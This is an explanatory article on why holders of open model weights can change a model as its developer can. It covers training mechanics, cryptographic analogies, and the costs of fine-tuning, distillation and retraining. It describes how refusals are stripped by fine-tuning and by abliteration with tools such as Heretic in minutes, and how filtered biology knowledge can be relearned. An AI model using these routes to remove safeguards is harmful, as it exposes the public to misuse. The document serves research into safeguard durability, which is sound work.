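# Why anyone holding open model weights can in principle do whatever the original developer can

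## What does a person hold after downloading a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and together with the model's published design they determine what it computes. A person who has the file can run the model, inspect it or train it further without asking the developer. The strongest models are still closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet. However, the best open-weight models have trailed them by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to *Open-weight models*, a data page from the research institute Epoch AI.

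A holder here means anyone other than the developer who has a full copy of the weights and can read and change every number in it. The equal-powers claim is that a holder can change the model in any way the developer can, unless the developer has kept back a secret, data or compute (processing time on suitable chips). To judge that claim, readers need some idea of how training works and what a developer publishes.

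### Weights, loss and a single training step

An architecture is a formula with blanks, and the weights are the numbers that fill them. For example, a model with two weights, a and b, could have the architecture "output = a × input + b". If a is 2 and b is 1, an input of 3 gives an output of 7.

Suppose the trainer wants 10 for that input. The loss measures how far the output is from the desired one. A common choice is the squared difference, here (7 − 10)² = 9. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. For a it is 2 × (7 − 10) × 3 = −18, and for b it is 2 × (7 − 10) = −6. Both are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and raising a lowers it three times as fast as raising b.

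A training step moves every weight slightly against its gradient. The learning rate sets the size of the move. With a learning rate of 0.01, a becomes 2.18 and b becomes 1.06. The output for an input of 3 is now 7.6, and the loss has fallen from 9 to 5.76. Training repeats this step many times on many examples. Calculating a step requires the formula, the current weights, an example and a learning rate, but no record of how a came to be 2.

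Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means most of its weights sit in blocks called experts. For each token, a small router picks six of the 384 experts in each layer, so only 49 billion weights are used for any one token.

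### Pretraining, post-training and fine-tuning

In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) gives 33 trillion tokens for the Pro model, with up to 94.4 million tokens in each training step, which means at least about 350,000 steps. The learning rate stayed at 0.0002 for most of the run and fell to a tenth of that near the end. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no consistent way of answering questions.

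Post-training turns the base model into an assistant people can use. DeepSeek began by training separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. It trained each specialist on example questions with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a checker or judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

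DeepSeek then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation. A single student model writes an answer, and more than ten teacher models supply their own probabilities for each next token in it. The loss is a weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far the student's probabilities are from each teacher's. The trained student is the model DeepSeek published.

A model's personality and refusals come largely from post-training. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) attributes their ChatGPT-like personality to reinforcement learning techniques similar to those used for ChatGPT. During post-training, OpenAI also taught the models to refuse requests for illicit advice. Anyone who downloads the weights therefore gets the personality and refusals in the same file of numbers as the model's knowledge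 of chemistry or French.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less data than its first training used. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. It takes a lot of memory because the computer must store a gradient for each weight and usually one or two running averages as well. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses less memory. It leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some of the large matrices, or tables of numbers, that contain them. LoRA replaces each such matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, and training changes only B and A.

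A square matrix as wide as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's internal layers, with 7,168 rows and columns, has about 51 million entries. If B is sixteen columns wide and A is sixteen rows high, B and A together have only about 229,000 entries to train, or 0.45 per cent as many. This restricts the form of the correction, since sixteen columns cannot express every possible change to the full matrix. When training ends, the holder can add BA to W and save a model of the original size and shape.

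### What a release contains and what it leaves out

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a useful example because its developer released more than most users need and documented it in detail. DeepSeek offers the finished model and the base model for download on the model card, the page that accompanies the files. It also provides code for running them and scripts that convert a conversation into the model's input format. The table compares these with the other things that went into making the model.

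| Item | Purpose | Status for DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Produce the model's answers | Published |
| Base weights | Starting point for post-training | Published |
| Architecture, tokenizer and running code | Make the weights usable | Published |
| Training settings | Fix step sizes, batch sizes and the order of stages | Detailed for pretraining; for reinforcement learning, mostly by reference to earlier papers |
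| Training data | Supplies the examples | Described by type |
| Training code | Carries out the steps across many machines | Described; no download on the model card |
| Teachers and reward signals | Define good answers in post-training | Described; no download on the model card |
| Other earlier checkpoints | Allow a return to an earlier state | No download on the model card |
| Optimizer state | Lets a run resume smoothly | No download on the model card |
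| Secret keys | Would unlock or trigger hidden behaviour | No mention |

DeepSeek publishes no list of what it withheld, so the lower rows are based on what is missing from the downloads. Developers normally leave out most of these items. In *Understand open weights*, a course page for programmers, Copes tells readers not to expect the original dataset, optimizer state or exact training environment with released weights.

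The training data is the largest thing missing from the download. In separate technical documentation, DeepSeek (2026) says it pretrained on public data from the internet and data licensed from third parties, and its report lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents among the contents. Nobody could reassemble the 33 trillion tokens from these descriptions. OpenAI describes gpt-oss's training text even more briefly, as trillions of tokens with a focus on science and technology, coding and general knowledge.

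Whether a holder lacks a reward model is less clear. A conventional reward model is a separate network trained on human ratings to score answers. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, DeepSeek dropped that design and had the model under training grade answers itself against written rubrics. A holder therefore lacks the rubrics and the specialists but may have most of the ability to judge, since the published student learned from teachers trained this way. How much of that ability survived distillation would have to be measured.

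A retained checkpoint is a copy of the model from an earlier stage of training that the developer keeps but does not publish. DeepSeek evidently saved some, because its engineers rolled the training back to earlier states when the loss suddenly jumped. The published base model also comes from an earlier stage, and it is important because a holder can start from it and skip DeepSeek's post-training.

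The optimizer is the procedure that uses gradients to update the weights. Its state consists mainly of running averages of past gradients, which keep one unusual batch from changing the weights too much. Losing this state is a minor inconvenience, because a holder who continues training with empty averages soon rebuilds them. In DeepSeek's pretraining settings, the slowest average keeps 95 per cent of its old value at each step, so after a hundred steps, gradients from before those steps have 0.6 per cent of their original influence.

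The download also lacks the most precise copy of the weights. During post-training, DeepSeek's optimizer kept a master copy at 32-bit precision and rounded the expert weights to four bits for use, and the download contains the rounded values. This doesn't put a holder at a disadvantage in running the model, because DeepSeek's online service also generates text with four-bit weights. For further training, however, DeepSeek can start from the more precise copy.

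The list includes secret keys because a developer could in principle plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and keep the trigger private. DeepSeek mentions no backdoor, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because a developer who wanted to keep a trigger secret would not publish it in a model card.

Some developers publish much more than DeepSeek does. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses *open source* to mean the release of the entire production workflow, including source code and training data, and *open weights* to mean the release of the learned numbers alone. The European Open Source AI Index lists a model's data, weights, training code and documentation separately. An open-source model in this strict sense is still an open-weight model, but its holder has fewer missing parts to recreate.

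Having the file also doesn't mean having a machine that can run it. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train, but its file is 60.8 gibibytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. The smaller model runs on systems with 16 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is far larger, with 2.8 trillion weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports a download of 1.56 terabytes (about four and a half bits per weight), far more than an ordinary computer's working memory can hold.

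### Holders and customers

A customer of a hosted model sends text to the provider's computers and receives text back. The provider keeps the weights and controls each request. DeepSeek offers V4 both as a hosted model and as downloadable weights. Its API customers accept the company's terms of service, while people who download the weights receive them under the MIT License, a permissive software licence. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3. Such terms affect what holders may legally do, but the claim that they can do whatever the developer can is about technical ability.

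Providers can inspect what customers send. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes how Anthropic automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts. A downloaded model comes without these filters. Moonshot encountered such filters when it compared Kimi K3 with hosted competitors on 80 of its own programming tasks, some of which involved cybersecurity. The model card *Kimi K3* reports that ten tasks triggered a cyber guard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and hit "fallbacks" on another 13. These figures come from a rival's test, and a refusal may come from a model's training instead of a filter around it. But OpenAI can adjust the guard on GPT-5.6 Sol at any time without changing the model's weights.

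Providers also decide whether customers may train a model at all. OpenAI is closing, in stages, a service that lets customers fine-tune some of its models on its computers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a schedule of discontinued services, existing active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will work only until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on, whereas a fine-tuned copy of downloaded weights has no such expiry date.

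A company that relies on a hosted model can lose access to it. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a maker of programming tools, and proposed November 12, 2026 as the shutoff date. Cursor also has its own model, Composer, which is a fine-tuned version of Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, which summarized InfoWorld's reporting. Moonshot cannot disable Cursor's copy of Kimi the way OpenAI can shut off access to its hosted models.

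Much of what holders do with this freedom is routine. DeepSeek issued a new version of V4-Pro in August 2026. Within two weeks, NVIDIA (2026) had converted the weights to a different four-bit format and republished them under its own name on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, all without needing DeepSeek's servers.

### Why the difference in power matters

Anyone with the weights can also change the model in ways the developer would never want. OpenAI acknowledges in its gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around refusals, and that after release it could not add protections or revoke access. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers assessed this risk by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release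 the models.

Some people want a published model's safeguards, or more broadly its character (the values and habits of conduct that post-training gives it), to withstand retraining by outsiders. Most of them also want the developer to remain able to correct the model, since developers make mistakes and a character that nobody can change would preserve those mistakes.

The provider of a hosted model can train its weights while preventing customers from doing so without permission. Once the weights are published, anyone who downloads them can train them without permission. A safeguard inside the weights would then have to block a stranger's training steps but not the developer's, although both start from essentially the same numbers.

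## Why should holding the weights give the same technical powers as the developer?

A training step doesn't depend on who carries it out. In the two-weight model, the first step brought the weights to a = 2.18 and b = 1.06. A second step on the same example, with the same learning rate, moves them to 2.324 and 1.108. A stranger who has downloaded the earlier pair and knows the example gets the same numbers as the developer.

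The equal-powers claim extends this observation to every change a developer might make. Such a change has the form

new weights = U(weights, data, secret, compute)

where U is a procedure that anyone can run. The weights are the numbers before the change. Data covers everything that steers the training, including the examples, the scores for answers, the learning rate and the random seed that fixes the order of the examples. A secret is a piece of information, such as a long random key, that only the developer has and that nobody else can feasibly work out or guess. Compute is the number of operations that the person running U can afford. The argument then has four premises and a conclusion:

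1. A holder has a full copy of the weights and can read and change every number in it.
2. Whatever the developer does to the weights, it does by running some procedure U on weights, data, secrets and compute.
3. Anyone can run U, because no step in it depends on the identity of the person running it.
4. The same procedure gives the same result when its inputs are the same.
5. Therefore, if the developer can produce a certain new model and a holder cannot, the holder must lack some of the data, a secret or some of the compute.

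Two people who train with the same inputs have the same chance of getting any particular result, which is enough for the argument even though training is not perfectly repeatable. Large machines add up numbers in a varying order, so rounding errors differ from run to run, even with the same random seed. This affects the developer as much as anyone else.

The definition of "secret" above is narrower than "anything the developer knows and others don't". Under that broader definition, any advantage the developer had would count as a secret, so no evidence could count against the claim. Under the narrower one, a good recipe for fine-tuning, for example, is not a secret, because other people can find one by trial and error.

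The claim also covers only the model itself. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that a hosted service's filters and access controls don't carry over to open weights, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights.

### The rule from cryptography behind the argument

The idea that security should rest only on a secret key comes from military ciphers. In January 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements in *La cryptographie militaire* for a cipher that an army could use over a long period. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, codebooks or machines, not the key. An army that gives the same apparatus to many officers has to expect the enemy to capture a copy. His third requirement was that the correspondents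 could change the key whenever they liked.

In *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) generalizes from these two requirements that a security system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace, because every secret is a possible point of failure.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Claude Shannon described a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, with the key selecting one of them. He assumed that the enemy knows the whole family and how likely each key is, so the intended reader's only advantage is knowing which key is in use. If the family has just one member, the reader and the enemy have the same information, and the cipher gives no secrecy. A developer that publishes its weights and has no secret is in a similar position, because anyone holding the weights has the same information as the developer.

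The comparison has limits. Kerckhoffs and Shannon advised designers to assume that the enemy had the system, whereas a holder of open weights actually has it. A cipher also keeps outsiders from reading a message, while a safeguard inside open weights has to let people run the model but stop them from changing it.

Researchers brought the principle into machine learning when they began to study attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) studied programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag anything unusual. It assumed that an attacker knows the learning algorithm but would find the training data and the trained model harder to get. Because an attacker who listens to the same network can collect similar traffic and train a similar model, the paper assumed that the attacker knows the trained model too.

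In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) described an attacker with "perfect knowledge" of a classifier, including its trained weights. They tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files. Their method used gradients, as training does, but to change the file rather than the weights, step by step, until the detector rated the file as harmless. The detectors were easy to evade.

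Such attacks later became known as white-box attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines white-box access as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, and cites Kerckhoffs's principle as the reason to assume attackers have it. The paper allows a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. One fixed random vector added to every output would fail the second condition, because an attacker could recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A secret built into published weights has trouble meeting the first, because the developer cannot replace it in copies that people have already downloaded.

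A holder of open weights differs from the usual white-box attacker in two ways. First, most holders don't have the training data, which *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the white-box attacker along with the weights. Second, the white-box attackers in this research change only the model's inputs. Carlini and colleagues mention an attacker who flips bits in the weights, but only as an example of what their subject excludes. Holders routinely change the weights, so *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker white-box access plus full control of later fine-tuning, including the data, objective, optimizer and length.

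### Reaching a model, affording it and knowing how to make it

The statement that holders can do whatever the developer can could mean that they can produce the same model, that they can do so at a similar cost, or that they know how to do so. The argument proves only that they can produce the same model, given the same inputs.

This is a weak result. A holder can change every number in the file, so a holder who somehow knew the numbers in the developer's next version could type them in, but so could anyone with a blank file of the right size. The hard part is finding the right numbers. The argument shows that a holder can find them by the developer's own method if the inputs are available, but it sets no limit on how much those inputs cost.

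To compare costs, it helps to define a cost ratio for each change:

cost ratio = cost of the change to a holder ÷ cost of the same change to the developer

If a holder and the developer start from the same weights, use the same data and pay the same price for computing, the ratio of the holder's cost to the developer's is 1. If a change costs the developer $50 and a holder $5,000, the ratio is 100, but the holder may still be able to afford it. Almost no one except a large company could afford a change that costs each of them $100 million, even though its ratio is 1. Anyone judging a safeguard therefore needs to know the holder's actual cost as well as the ratio. A safeguard that makes retraining equally expensive for everyone also leaves the ratio at 1, and it makes the developer's own corrections harder.

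Costs are comparable only if the change is described completely. Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability. An attacker who removes the refusals but ruins the model has made a different and less useful change.

Manufacturers of safes already rate their products against attackers with limited tools and time. Qi and colleagues give the example of a TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could make a similar claim about its weights by stating the methods and the budget they withstand. A general claim of durability is much harder to support. According to Qi and colleagues, a developer making one would have to test it against all the ways an attacker might modify the weights.

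The third premise requires only that anyone can run the procedure, not that everyone knows which examples to collect or which learning rate will work. Shannon thought designers must expect an enemy to discover their system eventually, and published research speeds up that discovery for AI models. But it could still take a long time, and a developer may care a great deal about a one-year lead.

### Are secrets, data and compute the only exceptions?

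Developers have several advantages that are not obviously secrets, data or compute. The table sets out how each one relates to the argument.

| What a holder may lack | Kind of advantage | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | Helps in choosing U and its data | Saves failed runs and time |
| Retained checkpoint | A different starting point for U | Can offer a way around the developer's own safeguard |
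| Optimizer state | Product of earlier data and compute | Makes resumed training smoother at first |
| Signing key | A secret kept outside the model | Lets the developer vouch for a file |
| Right to use the model under its licence | Legal permission | None on technical ability |

A holder who lacks the developer's know-how can make up for it with compute. Suppose the developer knows the right settings and trains once, while the holder has to try 50 combinations to find them. If each run costs the same, the holder pays 50 times as much, not counting labor. The holder still gets the same result, so lacking know-how doesn't limit what a holder can do in principle, though it can make it much more expensive.

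A developer can use a secret signing key to attach a digital signature to a file, proving that the file came from the developer and has not been altered since. A holder who changes the weights cannot produce a valid signature for the new file. The signature helps people who want the original model, but the altered model runs just as well without it.

The list does not account for a checkpoint the developer has kept. The formula for U begins with the current weights, and the argument assumes that both parties start from the published ones. A developer may instead go back to a copy it saved before adding a safeguard. Even if the safeguard made the published weights impossible to retrain, the developer could train the older copy as easily as before.

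The equal-powers claim holds only if the checkpoint can be described as either a secret or a product of data and compute, and "secret" is more accurate. The developer has the checkpoint, U can take it as an input, and nobody else can guess its billions of weights. Unlike with a short key, though, others may be able to build a good substitute. Someone with enough data and compute could train a similar model, although its weights would be different and the training could be enormously expensive. A developer that publishes its base model, as DeepSeek did, gives away part of the advantage of having the checkpoint.

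### The holder moves after the developer

The developer of a safeguard is also at a disadvantage because it must finish the safeguard before release, while holders choose their methods afterwards.

Goodfellow (2018) defines the problem partly by who moves first in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on attacks that fool models with unusual inputs. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. The attacker can adapt to the defence when the defender moves first, which Goodfellow calls "extremely difficult" for the defender and the main reason the problem remains unsolved. He adds that studying white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, implies that the defender moves first, since the defence must exist before the attacker can know it.

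The provider of a hosted model can keep adjusting its filters, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

A developer could train its safeguard for longer to prepare it for longer attacks, but Zloczower and colleagues argue that the attacker sees the finished weights before choosing how long to train. If a safeguard withstands 1,000 training steps but fails at 2,000, the attacker can run 2,000. Nothing enforces the safeguard after release, so it has to withstand longer attacks than its designers tried.

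Still, acting after the developer helps the holder most when there is a practical way to undo the safeguard. A cipher's designer also acts first and publishes the method, but a good cipher stays secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform. A safeguard could likewise hold if every way of undoing it took too much computation.

### Encrypted weights and secure hardware

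A developer could encrypt its weights and sell them inside a chip that decrypts them internally and never releases them. Buyers could run the model on their own premises but could not read or change the weights, which would hinder retraining. This does not contradict the claim that holders have the same technical powers as the developer. The argument's first premise is that holders have full access to the weights, and these buyers do not, so they are not holders.

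*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) cites Kerckhoffs and proposes using a secret key to defend classifiers against inputs designed to fool them. The attacker knows the architecture, has the training data and can see the output for each input, but has no direct access to one secret block. The proposal deliberately excludes the white-box case. If a developer similarly kept one essential block of a language model on its own servers, people who downloaded the rest would have only part of the weights.

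This protection lasts only until someone extracts the weights. After that, anyone who receives a copy has the same technical powers as any other holder. Even a perfect chip has to show its user the model's outputs, which are enough for a slower kind of copying. Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who did not know the trained classifier. Such an attacker can collect similar data, use the target classifier to label it and train a substitute on the labeled data. Goodfellow calls this approach model theft.

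### Distillation and retraining limit what any safeguard can cost

Holders can also train on the model's outputs, which puts an upper limit on the work needed to undo a safeguard. DeepSeek used distillation to combine its specialist models, and a holder could use the same method, with the published model as the teacher, to train a student without the safeguard.

This works because a tamper-resistant safeguard depends on how the teacher's weights respond to training, and the student has its own weights. Training the student only requires running the teacher, which the safeguard must allow if the model is to be useful. The student might pick up refusals from the teacher's outputs, but it would have no special resistance to retraining, so ordinary fine-tuning could remove them.

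The last resort is to ignore the published weights and pretrain a new model from scratch, which no safeguard in the old weights can affect.

A standard rule of thumb gives the approximate cost of each route. For every token, running a model takes about two operations per parameter (another word for a weight): one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the gradients takes about four more. Training therefore needs roughly

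operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

and generating text needs 2 × parameters × tokens. The rule leaves out some smaller costs. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights used for each token count, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining comes to 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

Pretraining a smaller model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Distilling it into a student of the same size on 10 billion tokens takes 6.4 × 10²⁰ operations, with 1.6 × 10²⁰ to generate the training text with the teacher and 4.8 × 10²⁰ to train the student. The times below assume a single chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second.

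| Route | Operations | Time on one chip | Multiple of the fine-tuning cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 20 minutes | 1 |
| Distillation on 10 billion tokens | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 18.5 days | About 1,300 |
| Retraining on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 57 years | 1.5 million |

In practice one chip might not have enough memory, and generating text often uses a chip less efficiently than training does. The differences between the routes are large enough to remain after correcting for these problems. A thousand chips could in principle finish the retraining in about three weeks.

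Suppose the developer can make some change by fine-tuning a retained checkpoint for 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, and a safeguard completely blocks direct fine-tuning of the published model. A holder can distil the published model into a student and fine-tune that instead. The fine-tuning adds less than a thousandth to the holder's compute, so the holder still needs about 1,300 times as much as the developer. If distillation doesn't produce a good enough student, the holder can retrain, which raises the ratio to about 1.5 million. No safeguard can push it higher, because retraining avoids the safeguard.

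The lower ceiling depends on how good the student is. Ten billion tokens is one fifteen-hundredth of the teacher's pretraining text. Each token can teach the student more than ordinary text would, since a holder can record the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. But a student starting from random weights may need many more tokens to match its teacher in every subject. At eight operations per parameter for each token, distillation takes less compute than retraining up to about 11 trillion tokens, so the student could train on far more than ten billion before reaching the higher ceiling. A holder who wants the model for one narrow purpose may need far less than a full copy.

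A safeguard can be worth having below these ceilings. Lengthening the job from twenty minutes to eighteen days on one chip would deter casual users but hardly trouble a well-funded group. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) restricts its threat model to attackers who have full access to the weights but lack the budget to distil the model or train one from scratch.

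Both ceilings concern compute, but data can be harder to replace. Distillation passes on only what the teacher can show in its outputs, not what it never learned. If a developer removed all papers on a certain virus before pretraining, the student will have no more information about that virus than the teacher does, however many tokens the teacher generates. The same is true if the developer erased the knowledge later and left no trace in the weights. Retraining has a similar limit, since 7.2 × 10²³ operations are useless without trillions of tokens to train on. In either case, the holder must get the missing data elsewhere.

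## How far do the developer's compute, data and know-how keep it ahead?

A holder can remove a model's refusals in minutes, but may spend millions of dollars on the same model and still not match the best closed systems. The developer's lead therefore depends on what the holder wants to change. The table lists four changes in order of cost for a model without tamper-resistant safeguards. Dollar amounts here and below assume a data-centre chip rents for $2 an hour.

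| Change | What it mainly takes | Cost to a holder |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | A free program | Under 10 minutes on ordinary hardware |
| Changing persona or opinions | Several thousand example conversations | About 20 minutes on one chip for a model with 8 billion weights |
| Restoring missing knowledge | The missing text | More than 34 chip-hours ($68) for a model with 6.9 billion weights, plus the cost of the text |
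| Adding frontier capability, on a level with the strongest models | A better base model, more data and expertise | More than a seven-figure budget, judging by one test |

The figures come from different models and different kinds of evidence, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact differences between them.

### Removing refusals

In 2023 and 2024, several research groups showed that a short run of supervised fine-tuning could remove refusals from open-weight models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers had struggled to make post-training safeguards survive more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

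Many people now remove a model's refusals with a method called abliteration, which edits the weights directly. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of intermediate numbers called activations. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a single pattern across the activations, called a direction, could determine whether a model refused. The pattern is strong when the model is about to refuse and weak when it is about to help. Abliteration changes the weights so that the model can no longer produce this pattern, while leaving most of what the model knows in place.

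Financial Times journalists, working with Alice, a company that sells AI safety testing, used a free program called Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the newspaper's 2026 report. The altered model then answered questions the original had refused. Alice says it has also abliterated models from six families. The company has a commercial interest in showing that such models are dangerous, but the ten-minute figure comes from the newspaper.

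Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of the model's release.

WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR report, counts more than 6,000 abliterated models listed on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) counts more than 6,500 models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July. This wider definition may explain the higher total.

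These counts don't measure how many people use altered models, since one person can upload a dozen versions of the same model or download one file many times. But they do show that most users never have to remove the refusals themselves, because one holder can do it and publish the result for everyone else. Users may not even need a machine that can run the model. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access to altered open-weight models through a web browser.

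Removing refusals doesn't have to make a model less capable. OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss with reinforcement learning that rewarded complying with unsafe requests, and the refusal rate fell to nearly zero. After OpenAI slightly adjusted the training settings, the model kept its performance on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Stokel-Walker reports on two altered versions of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The uploader of one claims that it still refuses 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Anthropic's researchers found that their version complied with every harmful request in their tests. The two parties used different tests, so the figures are weak evidence of which version is better.

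### Changing persona or opinions

A model can lose its refusals and still keep the personality its developer gave it. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism research consortium NCITE, told NPR that some abliterated models, meaning models whose refusals have been removed, have a "bubbly persona" and cheerfully encourage users who talk about building a bomb. A holder who wants a different personality has to train for it separately.

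To give an assistant a different manner or different opinions, someone with the weights would usually fine-tune the model on conversations that show them. Ten thousand conversations of a thousand tokens each come to 10 million tokens. By the compute formula, training a model with 8 billion weights on that much text takes about 20 minutes on one chip. If another model of the same size writes the conversations, generating them adds about seven minutes. These calculated times cover only the machine's work, and deciding what the conversations should teach could take a person much longer.

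Companies already retrain one another's models in this way. The search company Perplexity, for example, made R1-1776 by giving DeepSeek-R1 further post-training. OpenAI cites R1-1776 as an example of an uncensored model.

Giving a model a new persona takes little training, for much the same reason that removing refusals does. Pretraining exposed the model to text by people with many different manners and views, and it can already imitate many of them. Fine-tuning only has to make one of them the default.

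### Restoring missing knowledge

Facts are different, because a model can't be made to use a fact it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested how much protection this gives. They trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about biology that could be relevant to weapons. To avoid working with dangerous information, they measured proxy knowledge, meaning related facts that are fairly harmless in themselves.

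Their filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers. The strong version removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which took out 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. A weaker version passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier, which kept about half of them. Even when the team used the classifier in both stages, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation required.

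Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers then asked multiple-choice questions about the filtered subject, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43.0 per cent right and the strongly filtered one 35.4 per cent. In a harder format, where the model never saw the options side by side, the scores were 36.3 and 24.4 per cent. Random guessing gives 25 per cent in both formats. The two models' averages on general tests were nearly the same, at 56.1 and 55.5 per cent.

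Next, the researchers simulated a holder who has the missing text. They fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 papers about the filtered subject, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted the fine-tuning throughout, more than ten times as long as the best post-training safeguards had lasted.

In another test, the team fine-tuned models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to the filtered biology. The filtered models learned nothing about the subject. Unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, quickly regained their knowledge of it. The articles did not supply that knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights.

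#### The cost of relearning

By the paper's figures, an attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, while pretraining one model took about 15,632 chip-hours.

relearning tokens ÷ pretraining tokens = 305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055 per cent

relearning chip-hours ÷ pretraining chip-hours = 34 ÷ 15,632 ≈ 0.22 per cent

The shares differ partly because the attack ran on a different type of chip and in much smaller batches, which can use a chip less efficiently. The attack was also shorter than its number of steps suggests, because each step covered at most 32,768 tokens, compared with about 4.2 million in a pretraining step. The whole attack used as much text as 73 steps of pretraining.

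These shares are minimums, because the attack ended before it had overcome the filtering. Training the model once on everything the strong filter removed gives a rough upper estimate. If those documents were of average length, they would contain about 47 billion tokens, or 8.5 per cent of the pretraining text. Training on them would take roughly 1,300 chip-hours and cost about $2,700. Longer documents would raise the cost, and nobody has shown that this training would restore the knowledge completely. Still, by this estimate, many individuals could afford the relearning, provided they have the text.

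O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that the cost of computing would stop anyone. They argue that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more, and they expect good training text to be the bottleneck. The WMDP project, which assembled the papers used in the attack, spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. That total includes work on subjects other than biology, but it is about 3,000 times the $68 that 34 chip-hours would cost. A collection of truly dangerous information might be harder to assemble because it would require rarer expertise.

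The protection depends on the text staying scarce. In this experiment it was not scarce, because the team pretrained on a public collection of web pages that still contains the documents the filter removed. Someone who has paid to assemble a specialist collection can also share it, and other holders of the weights then pay only for the computing.

#### Why knowledge takes longer to restore than compliance

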